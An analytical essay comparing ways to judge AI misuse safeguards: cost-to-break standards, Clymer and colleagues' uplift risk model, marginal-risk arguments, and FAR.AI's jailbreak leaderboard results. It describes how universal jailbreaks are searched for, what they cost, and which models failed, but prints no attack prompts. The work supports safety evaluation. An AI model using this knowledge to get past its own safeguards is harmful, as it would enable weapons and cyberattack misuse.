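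Some attackers can also afford the full price of breaking safeguards. OpenAI's scenarios include an intrusion into banks with consequences worth billions of dollars. A group that expected to keep even a small part of that could rationally spend millions on a jailbreak. Anthropic says it expects adversaries who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to break its safeguards. Its concern about well-resourced attackers was also one reason it widened Fable 5's biology classifiers to cover most biology requests.

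Deterrence by cost looks unreliable against rich attackers. A defender of the standard could answer that they need the model least, since a state with its own hackers and laboratories gains less from a chatbot than a lone amateur does. That answer was reasonable for weaker models, but it is less convincing for Fable 5, because Anthropic worries that well-resourced attackers would seek its help with highly risky biological research. Delay may still work against these attackers because they can still be detected, although they can buy more accounts.

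OpenAI seems to have accepted some of this. With GPT-5.6, it said it was comparatively less concerned about jailbreaks that work on a single task, and one of its two aims was to stop small groups with moderate skill and few resources from attacking poorly defended targets. Two months later, its threat model for GPT-6 Astra covered repeated attempts, work split into fragments, and the stolen identities of trusted users, and included well-resourced attackers as well as small operations. OpenAI still gave priority to reusable jailbreaks, but it also tracked those that worked on one task if they enabled an important step towards severe harm. The claim about exponentially rising cost no longer appears. These changes make the argument more realistic but also harder to make, because the developer can't assume that a failed turn sets the attacker back.

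### When effort becomes cheap

A standard based on how much effort it takes to break safeguards becomes weaker when that work can be automated. OpenAI has built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which learns new strategies by practising against other models. According to OpenAI, such attackers make its testing more effective for a given amount of computing. Other people will presumably build similar tools, and they may then only have to pay for running a program to do a search that takes a skilled person weeks.

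The search on GPT-5.6 used 700,000 hours of computing, which would cost about $700,000 if an hour on an A100 costs one dollar. A criminal gang with good revenues could pay that, but it would have trouble repeating the search because it can't run GPT-5.6 on its own machines. It would have to send its attempts through OpenAI's service, where each one leaves a record and may lead to a ban.

Developers also have an advantage in learning why attacks fail. OpenAI's automated attackers can read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and OpenAI can train against what they find. Astra's much higher refusal rate on jailbreak prompts suggests that this works. For now, automation probably helps the developer more than the attacker, as long as the developer searches first and keeps outsiders from testing freely. But the developer has to find and close every serious gap, because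 an attacker needs only one. Even after that training, OpenAI's automated searches on Astra found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits.

### How much is too much?

The companies rarely give a number for how hard safeguards must be to break. OpenAI wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort". Anthropic describes successful jailbreaks of Fable 5 as "very costly and high-effort to produce". When it launched the model, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, without producing a universal jailbreak. But it didn't say how many hours would have been enough, so the figure can't show that the safeguards passed.

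Anthropic's proposed severity ratings come closer to measuring this cost. They cover how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much human effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily people can obtain it. The last two are about cost. But the ratings sort jailbreaks from low to high severity, and a developer could use them without saying what level of cost justifies a release.

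The wording of Anthropic's claims has also changed. In June, it said that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In September, it said it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" of Fable 5.1, and it used almost the same words for Claude Opus 5.5. Under the June proposal, a universal jailbreak that was hard to obtain and use would score low on two of the four criteria, so it might not count as critical. Anthropic's example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that someone was already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. If "critical" still means something like that, the September statements rule out very little.

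Arguments about particular bypasses are also hard to settle without a published figure to measure them against. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

A developer could state how long a team with given skills, budget and access would need to find a universal jailbreak, and how long the team could then use it before the developer noticed. There are reasonable grounds for not publishing such figures, since the cost of an attack depends on the attacker's skill and inside knowledge, and can fall suddenly when someone finds a better method. But a safe's rating has the same limitations, and it is useful because it specifies the tools and the time. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, has estimated the dollar cost of breaking safeguards, so at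 least part of this is measurable. The time to detection is harder for outsiders to test because only the developer can see its own traffic, and Anthropic's version of the standard depends most on that figure.

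## The view that estimated risk must fall below a stated limit

Some researchers want developers to estimate how much harm to expect from a model with its safeguards in place, and to release it only if the estimate falls below a limit set beforehand. The expected harm depends on how long the safeguards would hold against an attacker, how often people would attack them, and how much damage a successful attacker could do. Safeguards that take an attacker two months to break might therefore be ample for one model and far too weak for another.

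*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, describes draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST recommended that organisations decide what level of misuse risk is unacceptable and deploy a model only if the risk stays below that level. But the draft did not explain how to estimate this risk.

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, is the fullest attempt to fill this gap. It concerns an imaginary developer whose assistant, without safeguards, would give people real help in causing some large-scale harm. The developer turns its qualitative risk levels into numbers, such as expected deaths or financial damage per year, and picks a limit. The attackers are novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more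 than two weeks on it.

### Measuring how much the safeguards slow people down

The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that specialists think a real attacker would make. The set should cover each stage of causing the harm, in the proportions an attacker would need. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute milder ones, provided it trained the safeguards to refuse both equally thoroughly. The people who build the safeguards don't see the set, because they might tune the system to the test.

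A red team then tries to get the model to answer the requests. Its members can reword a request, split it into parts, or start with whichever looks easiest. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. A curve for each tester shows how many requests they have got fulfilled after a given amount of time. If a tester gets nothing for 200 hours and then everything at once, they have probably found a universal jailbreak. A slow, steady climb suggests that each request needs its own jailbreak.

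Clymer and colleagues want the testers to be better at breaking safeguards than the novices they stand in for, so that any error makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. The developer hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them should own shares in the company. Bounty hunters also take part, and earn money only for requests they get past the safeguards.

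When the system would have banned a tester, the developer tells the tester and adds time to their score instead of enforcing the ban. If the bans were real, testers would spend much of their time opening new accounts, and the results would be erratic. Another team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts. Testers can't break the law, so experts have to estimate how much faster a criminal would be.

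Rapid repairs also complicate the test. The imaginary developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has found. A novice with a universal jailbreak might make only a few useful requests before the next repair, because they would spend the rest of the day on other work. A tester could use the same jailbreak to complete the whole set of requests in an afternoon. The developer therefore also retrains whenever a tester has completed a fixed number of requests, three in the example. Real repairs can take much longer. Anthropic's work on Fable 5's classifier took two weeks.

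Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves and extends the trend beyond the time the testers spent. This is one of the weaker steps, because a newly found jailbreak can make the curve jump. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously so that the developer has to extrapolate less.

### From time lost to expected harm

Sometimes the curve alone shows that a novice has no reason to use the assistant, because getting past the safeguards would take more time than the assistant would save. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues propose an uplift model, a set of equations that estimate harm from the time lost. They compare a world with no assistant ("none"), one with an assistant that answers everything ("pre", for pre-mitigation), and one with an assistant behind safeguards ("post").

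| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts, here per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | How the time that people are willing to invest is distributed | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with an unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
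| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per day with an unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | The red team's curves |

The assistant's uplift U is the risk R with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

U = R_post − R_none

Each risk is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success over everyone who tries:

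R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The integrals run from zero to infinity, so they count people who give up early as well as people who keep going for years. The last equation brings in the safeguards:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r/Q is the time a novice would need to make r requests without safeguards. A novice who faces safeguards needs that time plus the time lost to them to reach the same chance of success. E(r) varies between attackers, so a full calculation would average over its possible values.

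The paper's formula for R_none appears to have a misprint. It uses p_pre, the success curve for the unguarded assistant, but it should use p_none according to the paper's definitions. The version above corrects this. The printed formula would compare the safeguarded assistant with an unguarded one, so almost any safeguard would appear to make the world safer than having no assistant.

An invented example shows how the equations work. Suppose 20 novices a year attempt an attack, and anyone who finishes the work has a 5% chance of success. With an AI assistant that has no safeguards, the work takes 30 days and involves three harmful requests a day, or 90 in total. The red team finds that getting that many requests past the safeguards adds 60 days, so the work takes 90 days with safeguards in place. Without AI, it would take 120 days. The longer the work takes, the fewer people finish it.

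| Situation | Days of work | Share who persist | Expected successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 3% | 0.03 | n/a |
| Unguarded assistant | 30 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Safeguards defeated by a shared universal jailbreak | 30 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The safeguards reduce the added risk from 0.37 successes a year to 0.02, or one extra success every 50 years. If each success killed 2,000 people, that would be 40 expected deaths a year, which the developer would compare with its limit. This figure is an average over many years, most with no deaths and a few with a disaster.

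All of the benefit in this example comes from people giving up, because someone willing to work for 90 days still has a 5% chance of success. The result therefore depends heavily on f(t), the estimate of how patient attackers are, and a developer would learn little about a well-funded group from a calculation made for novices.

The equations can also give a negative uplift when the safeguards take very long to evade. If evasion took 100 days, the assisted route would take 130 days, longer than doing the work without AI. An attacker would then ignore the assistant, so the developer should treat the uplift as zero.

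Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and concede that some are false. One is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so a and D stay the same with or without it. But a capable assistant could lead more people to try, or help them build something worse. Clymer and colleagues respond that a developer can make every assumption conservative, so that it errs towards overstating the risk. Here, that would mean choosing higher values of a and D for the world with the assistant.

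### The claims that must all be true

The estimate is only one part of the safety case. Clymer and colleagues arrange the whole argument as a tree, with the claim that risk stays below the limit at the top and the claims that support it underneath. The main supporting claims are:

- The assistant can raise this kind of risk above the limit only by helping novices along the route to harm that the developer tested.
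- The tests and the uplift model overstate the risk, if anything, both now and a month ahead.
- The resulting estimate is below the limit, and the developer will correct any rise towards it within a month.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

The claim about the tests depends on four others. The requests must be representative, the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the deployed ones, the testers must be more skilled than the novices, and the model must behave in testing as it does in use. In total, the argument rests on 11 claims that aren't broken down further. If each had a 95% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be 57%, so a developer can't treat 95% confidence in each claim as 95% confidence in the conclusion. The chance of exceeding the limit isn't necessarily 43%, because if the estimate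 errs on the safe side, the risk may still be below the limit when one or two claims are false.

Laying out the claims makes it easier to see which ones no longer fit current models. One claim, for example, is that rare misbehaviour by the model is not a plausible threat, partly because the assistant can't cause large-scale harm on its own. That premise was reasonable for the hypothetical assistant described in 2025, but it would be hard to apply to GPT-6 Astra, which according to OpenAI can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

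The claim that only novices matter is also less plausible now, given Anthropic's concern about well-resourced attackers using Fable 5. A developer of such a model would need a separate argument covering those attackers, based on a more skilled red team and different estimates of how long the attackers would persist.

"Expert assessment" is the only evidence offered for the claims that the requests are representative, that the model's assumptions are conservative, and that the tested route is the only dangerous one. A reviewer can use the tree to find these judgements, but the argument still depends on them.

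### One month to correct a failure

New jailbreaks will appear after release, so the imaginary developer keeps testing. Its red team can spend months looking for weaknesses, track new methods online, and buy jailbreaks on the black market as an attacker might. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant.

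To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure. In each run, attempts start at random times, and on a chosen date someone releases a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. From then on, people partway through an attempt progress as fast as they would with an unguarded assistant. Averaged over many runs with the researchers' example settings, the yearly risk crossed the limit three months after the jailbreak.

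This delay exists because the work takes so long that most people who could benefit from the jailbreak still have a lot to do when it appears, which gives the developer time to respond. The paper describes the one-month figure as arbitrary and the right period as likely to depend on the threat.

The margin is smaller than it looks, because the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, whereas the developer's one-month deadline runs from when it identifies the rising risk. A jailbreak that attackers kept secret for more than two months could push the risk over the limit even if the developer then met its deadline. The simulation also keeps the number of people who make an attempt the same after the jailbreak, although a widely publicised one might well attract more.

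The simulation may also err in the other direction, because the pseudo-code printed with it appears to count the progress made before the jailbreak twice. If the plotted runs contain the same mistake, they overstate the risk after the jailbreak, and the true delay would be longer than three months.

The margin would be smaller in the invented example above. Someone who started work on the day of the jailbreak would finish in 30 days, just as the developer's month ran out. Someone already halfway through the 90-day route would need only another 15 days, so a careful developer would have to promise to respond faster.

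A one-month limit fails altogether for harms that take days. Suppose the unguarded work took three days instead of 30, as it might for some cyberattacks, and the other figures in the example stayed the same. The risk would rise to its unguarded level almost at once. A month at that level would add about 0.03 expected successes, compared with 0.02 in a whole year with safeguards. One such month each year would raise the yearly added risk to about 0.05, even if the safeguards held for the other eleven.

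Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave fast-moving threats to future work. They also consider their kind of safety case hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. This matters now because cybersecurity is where the strongest public models have reached the highest risk ratings. For fast attacks, a developer would need safeguards that rarely fail, or a way to cut off access within hours.

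### What companies have committed to

The leading developers have all published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve of these with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No framework gave the probability of a given harm that the company would accept, or set a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

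Some companies put numbers on the harm itself. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI, which develops the Grok models, refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. But a limit on risk also needs a probability, and these definitions are compatible with either a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of such a disaster each year.

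The companies express the rest of the test in words. OpenAI promises not to deploy highly capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what this means in practice. They cover jailbreak resistance, usage monitoring, and limiting some access to trusted users. Stelling and colleagues gave them the highest score of any company's qualitative safeguard thresholds, but the requirements don't specify how much of each safeguard is enough. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the standard "super vague" and found it unclear what level of assurance would satisfy it.

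Anthropic's 2025 policy was more specific about what safeguards had to prevent. They had to make it "highly unlikely" that people with realistic access and resources could consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. A red team could test this only after someone decided how often counts as "consistently" and how large an increase counts as "greatly."

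The policy has since changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the AI Safety Levels of earlier versions as if-then commitments. According to Anthropic (2026), the February 2026 rewrite introduced Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". An April update let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. Quantifying risk would supply the estimate needed for the comparison that Clymer and colleagues have in mind, but the comparison also needs a limit.

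Google DeepMind describes its "critical capability levels" as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Stelling and colleagues found that the company defined neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". The company was more precise about the theft of model weights, for which it matched its capability levels to a published scale of security levels from RAND, a research organisation. It did not name an external standard for misuse.

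Companies can set numerical thresholds when they want to. OpenAI's framework defines one threshold for AI self-improvement as a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Estimating the chance of a biological attack is harder than timing research progress, but that difficulty doesn't explain why companies set no targets for quantities they already measure, such as how often attacks on their safeguards succeed.

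The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign as one way to show compliance with the AI Act, also lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. Each signatory must define and justify its own criteria, submit its framework to the AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Risk tiers under the Code should be measurable, but they can be based on a model's capabilities, and the Code sets no common numerical limit on the probability of harm. This is still better than a purely private standard, because a regulator can question the companies' reasoning.

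The same company can have more than one definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, notes that the Preparedness Framework may define the term differently. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, still rating it under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch states that the company "significantly strengthened" its protections, but this only compares them with earlier safeguards and doesn't show that they are good enough.

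Loose wording also makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its promises. *After Mythos*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model that triggered the company's "High" rating for cybersecurity. Critics alleged that OpenAI released it without some of the safeguards that the rating required. With a numerical limit, such a dispute would at least be about evidence, whereas now the two sides can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what the company promised.

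A numerical limit, however, would need to specify how the number is measured. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models on existing safety benchmarks, rewording the questions and placing them in realistic scenarios. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers counted each item's worst result instead of the average. A company that promised a score of 80 could pass or fail depending on which method it used.

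### When the inputs are guesses

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the numbers. Of the seven inputs to the uplift model, only the time needed to evade the safeguards comes directly from testing them. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, and how long people planning mass murder would keep trying, with very little data on any of them.

Moderate errors in several inputs multiply. In the invented example, suppose there are 60 attempts a year rather than 20, the chance of success after finishing is 10% rather than 5%, and 9% of people rather than 5% persist for 90 days. None of these changes is outlandish, but together they raise the assistant's added risk from 0.02 to 0.36 successes a year, almost as much as the unguarded assistant added under the original guesses. A developer that wanted to release its model could reach nearly any answer by choosing inputs that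 each look reasonable.

Clymer and colleagues call their equations a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution whenever the conclusion depends on the details. They still argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Writing down an estimate of the number of attackers lets other people challenge it. A developer that refuses to make an estimate still has to decide whether to release, and its decision will imply some view of how many attackers there are.

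The authors also suggest choosing cautious inputs, but if the developer doubles every uncertain figure, the estimated risk may come out unacceptably high for assistants that are harmless in practice. The authors warn that such evaluations would be "crying wolf" and would needlessly burden companies.

Their reply is more convincing for some uses of the model than for others. In the example, the safeguards remove about 95% of the risk that the assistant adds. This percentage depends only on how many people persist for 30, 90 and 120 days, because the number of attempts, the chance of success after finishing and the damage per success cancel out. The model is therefore much better for estimating how far safeguards reduce risk, or which of two designs is stronger, than for estimating how much risk is left, which is what a limit applies to. The estimate can still show whether the risk is below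 the limit when it is so far from the limit that no plausible change in the inputs would reverse the answer.

Better studies could replace some of the guesses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that researchers should measure harmful uplift directly, by comparing what people can do with a frontier model to what they can do with conventional tools. Such experiments would improve the estimates of p_none and p_pre, at least for safe stand-in tasks. They couldn't show how many people will attempt an attack next year or how long attackers would keep trying, because study volunteers have different motives.

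Outside review could make developers less tempted to choose convenient inputs. ARI wants safety cases for models as capable as Claude Mythos, with independent evaluators checking the developer's claims before release. It considers safety cases necessary but probably not sufficient, because they can't govern dangerous capabilities that spread without any developer's decision, for example through published research.

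Schuett and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from the same uncertainty. They consider risk limits more principled than capability thresholds but think current risk estimates are too unreliable to determine whether a developer may release a model. They would use these estimates mainly to help set capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably, and as one input to a broader judgement. They still recommend safety cases for the most capable models.

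That compromise works well for a model that stays below its thresholds. Once a model crosses one, Schuett and colleagues would allow release only with "adequate mitigations", and someone must decide what counts as adequate. For models such as Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the developer must then again estimate how much risk remains with the safeguards in place, or find something easier to compare that risk with.

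## The view that safeguards should be judged against other available models

Even a developer that can't say how much risk remains can compare its model with others that people already use. This comparison can support two different standards. Under an added-danger standard, a release is acceptable if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, so a company can justify weak safeguards by pointing to a competitor's. Under a shared floor, every model must withstand the attacks that its peers already withstand, so when one company strengthens its safeguards, the others have to match them.

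### When a release adds nothing new

Risk researchers use "marginal risk" to mean the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in some baseline situation. The argument for using it is that a decision should depend on what it would change. Suppose a rival's model already gives attackers everything that a new model could, just as cheaply and easily. Blocking that help in the new model would hinder virologists and security engineers without stopping attackers, who would use the rival's model. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it defended Fable 5 against a report from Amazon, claiming that weaker models could match what the report showed.

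The comparison also requires fewer guesses than a full risk estimate. If two models offer the same help, a developer doesn't need to know how many people will attempt an attack, or how long they will persist, to conclude that the second model adds little. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies by a research centre on AI governance, describes marginal risk as a generally sensible measure that is easier to use than absolute risk.

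But a claim of "the same help" needs evidence. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) favours comparison with existing tools but concedes that most current evaluations don't do this systematically. The size of the underlying risk matters too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but with the increase measured in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

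The standard goes wrong when several companies apply it at once. If two models offer attackers the same help, each developer can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would change nothing because the other would still be available. Neither then has a reason to act, although they could remove the danger by acting together. If one developer does repair its safeguards, attackers can still get the same help from the other model, even though that model was judged to add no risk.

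A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* asks whether anyone would accept marginal-risk reasoning from a laboratory whose poor security gave it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. In one comment's example, three developers are each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The total chance is 99.2% with all three and 96% with any two, so each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, though any one alone would pose an 80% risk.

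### Clauses about competitors

Several companies have written this kind of comparison into their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, lets the company justify a deployment by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so it covers neither model once two companies offer the same dangerous ability.

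Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

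The companies have a reasonable motive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, points out that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors release models with weaker safeguards. If customers left for those competitors, the careful developer's safeguards would protect few people.

However, the clauses make each company's safeguards depend on everyone else's. When one company relaxes its safeguards, the baseline drops for the others, which may then relax theirs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of a worse version, in which companies count the models they expect competitors to release, so each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

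### Fourteen small steps

The added-danger standard can also permit a large increase in risk without anyone lowering their safeguards. If each new model gives attackers 5% more help than the best existing model, and its developer calls the difference negligible, the increases compound with each release.

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
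| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 5% | 10% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |
| 14th | 5% | 98% |

After fourteen releases that were each judged acceptable, attackers have almost twice as much help as they had before the first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially.

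A defender of the standard could correctly reply that most releases only match what the leading models can already do, so they add no risk that could compound. But new leading models do move the baseline, and releases come quickly. Five of the model reports from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, are dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, and all five cover models from Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

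A better reply is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reviewed company policies and found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean. With a fixed baseline and a limit of 10%, the second release in the table would already exceed it, at 10.25%.

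A baseline without AI models is workable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates and past cases, and then adds the models' effect. Clymer and colleagues also measure uplift relative to a world with no AI assistant.

The drawback of a fixed baseline is that developers can attribute danger to a model even if that danger would exist without it. A mediocre model released in 2026 would look alarming beside the technology of 2023, but withdrawing it might not reduce the danger. Developers need both a fixed baseline, to see whether the total risk has become intolerable, and a current one, to see how much a single company could reduce it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* similarly holds that comparison with other available models is useful but must not be the only comparison. If the total risk is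 too high and each company's share is small, the remedy has to cover several companies together.

### A floor built from what peers already do

FAR.AI has made the main attempt to define a shared minimum standard, publishing its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026 with test results for four models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ask that no known or easily discovered version of a set of common attacks should reliably get a frontier model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Some developers have already achieved this, so their competitors can't object that it is impossible. Failing shows that a developer has neglected defences that others use, though a model that passes may still be insecure.

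The test used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these requests. The other half stated their harmful purpose more plainly. The researchers collected 67 attack techniques, most adapted from public sources, which could form more than 100 million combinations. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer.

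Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three rounds. In each domain, a combination first had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests, and then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers tested those that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in the domain, and called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%). This is less demanding than the definition that Clymer and colleagues use, but a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of requests would still be very useful to an attacker.

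| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above an estimated $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above an estimated $14,000 |

The difference between the two pairs is too large to be explained by grading errors. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the automated graders missed about 24% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high. Testing also found no universal jailbreaks in the preceding models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

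The weaker pair did much better in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that it took only $58 to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested". But the technical report's cost estimates list no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert found 10 for the earlier Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5, while the other domains stayed about as weak or got worse. Apparently Grok's developer had improved its biology safeguards without doing the same elsewhere.

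### A price for something nobody found

The $58 and $278 figures are each the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. That method can't give a price when none are found, so for Fable 5 and Sol, Timm and colleagues calculated a lower bound using a statistical shortcut known as the rule of three.

If 3 in every 1,000 random combinations worked, a tester who tried 1,000 would have about a 5% chance (0.997^1000) of finding none that worked. A tester who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, an attacker would need to try about 333 combinations on average to find one that worked. Multiplying 333 by the number of tests per combination and the price of a test gives a lower bound on the attacker's average cost, which the report puts at $14,200.

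The $14,200 bound on the cost of breaking Fable 5 and Sol may be too high. An attacker can save money by trying each combination on 8 requests and running the full set of 103 tests only on those that look promising. For chemical threats, this reduced the estimated cost of breaking Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102, and of breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro from about $3,300 to $307. (These estimates exceed the simple averages partly because they include the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable.) The bound for Fable 5 and Sol stayed the same, apparently because it assumes that the attacker tests nearly every combination in full. If the attacker dropped almost all the failures after 8 tests, the same search would cost about $1,100.

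This correction would not change the ranking of the models, but the claim that costs differ by "over a hundredfold" might no longer hold. The bound is also of little use for comparing Fable 5 with Sol, because the report gives the same figure wherever the researchers found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology. The prices cover only fees for using the models, and an attacker would also have to pay for skilled work and for new accounts after bans.

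A more important limit is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries something, observes the result and adjusts, because running them against every model would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stall, so the omission probably helped Fable 5 and Sol the most. AISI's testers, who adapted their attacks and had inside information, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, was open about this choice and presented the test as a minimum that any deployed model should pass.

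### Where the floor stands now

FAR.AI tested the four models on its leaderboard in June and July 2026 and promised to update it as new models came out. OpenAI and Google have since released new generations. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a later comparison of the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models. It measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
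|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's model is still behind, but by far less than a hundredfold. The figures also show that a single attempt can succeed against OpenAI's newest models. The two tests measure different things, so they can't show how much Google has improved since July.

A model that refused every request would pass a floor based only on blocked attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that avoids this problem by also measuring whether models answer harmless requests. Any government that adopted a floor would need a similar measure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its standard a condition of public purchasing or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

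A floor set by other models' safeguards also doesn't limit the total risk. If every model became twice as dangerous and kept the same defences, all of them would still pass. The best current practice may also be inadequate, so matching it may not be enough. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes tests in which US Government Accountability Office investigators got past safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive.

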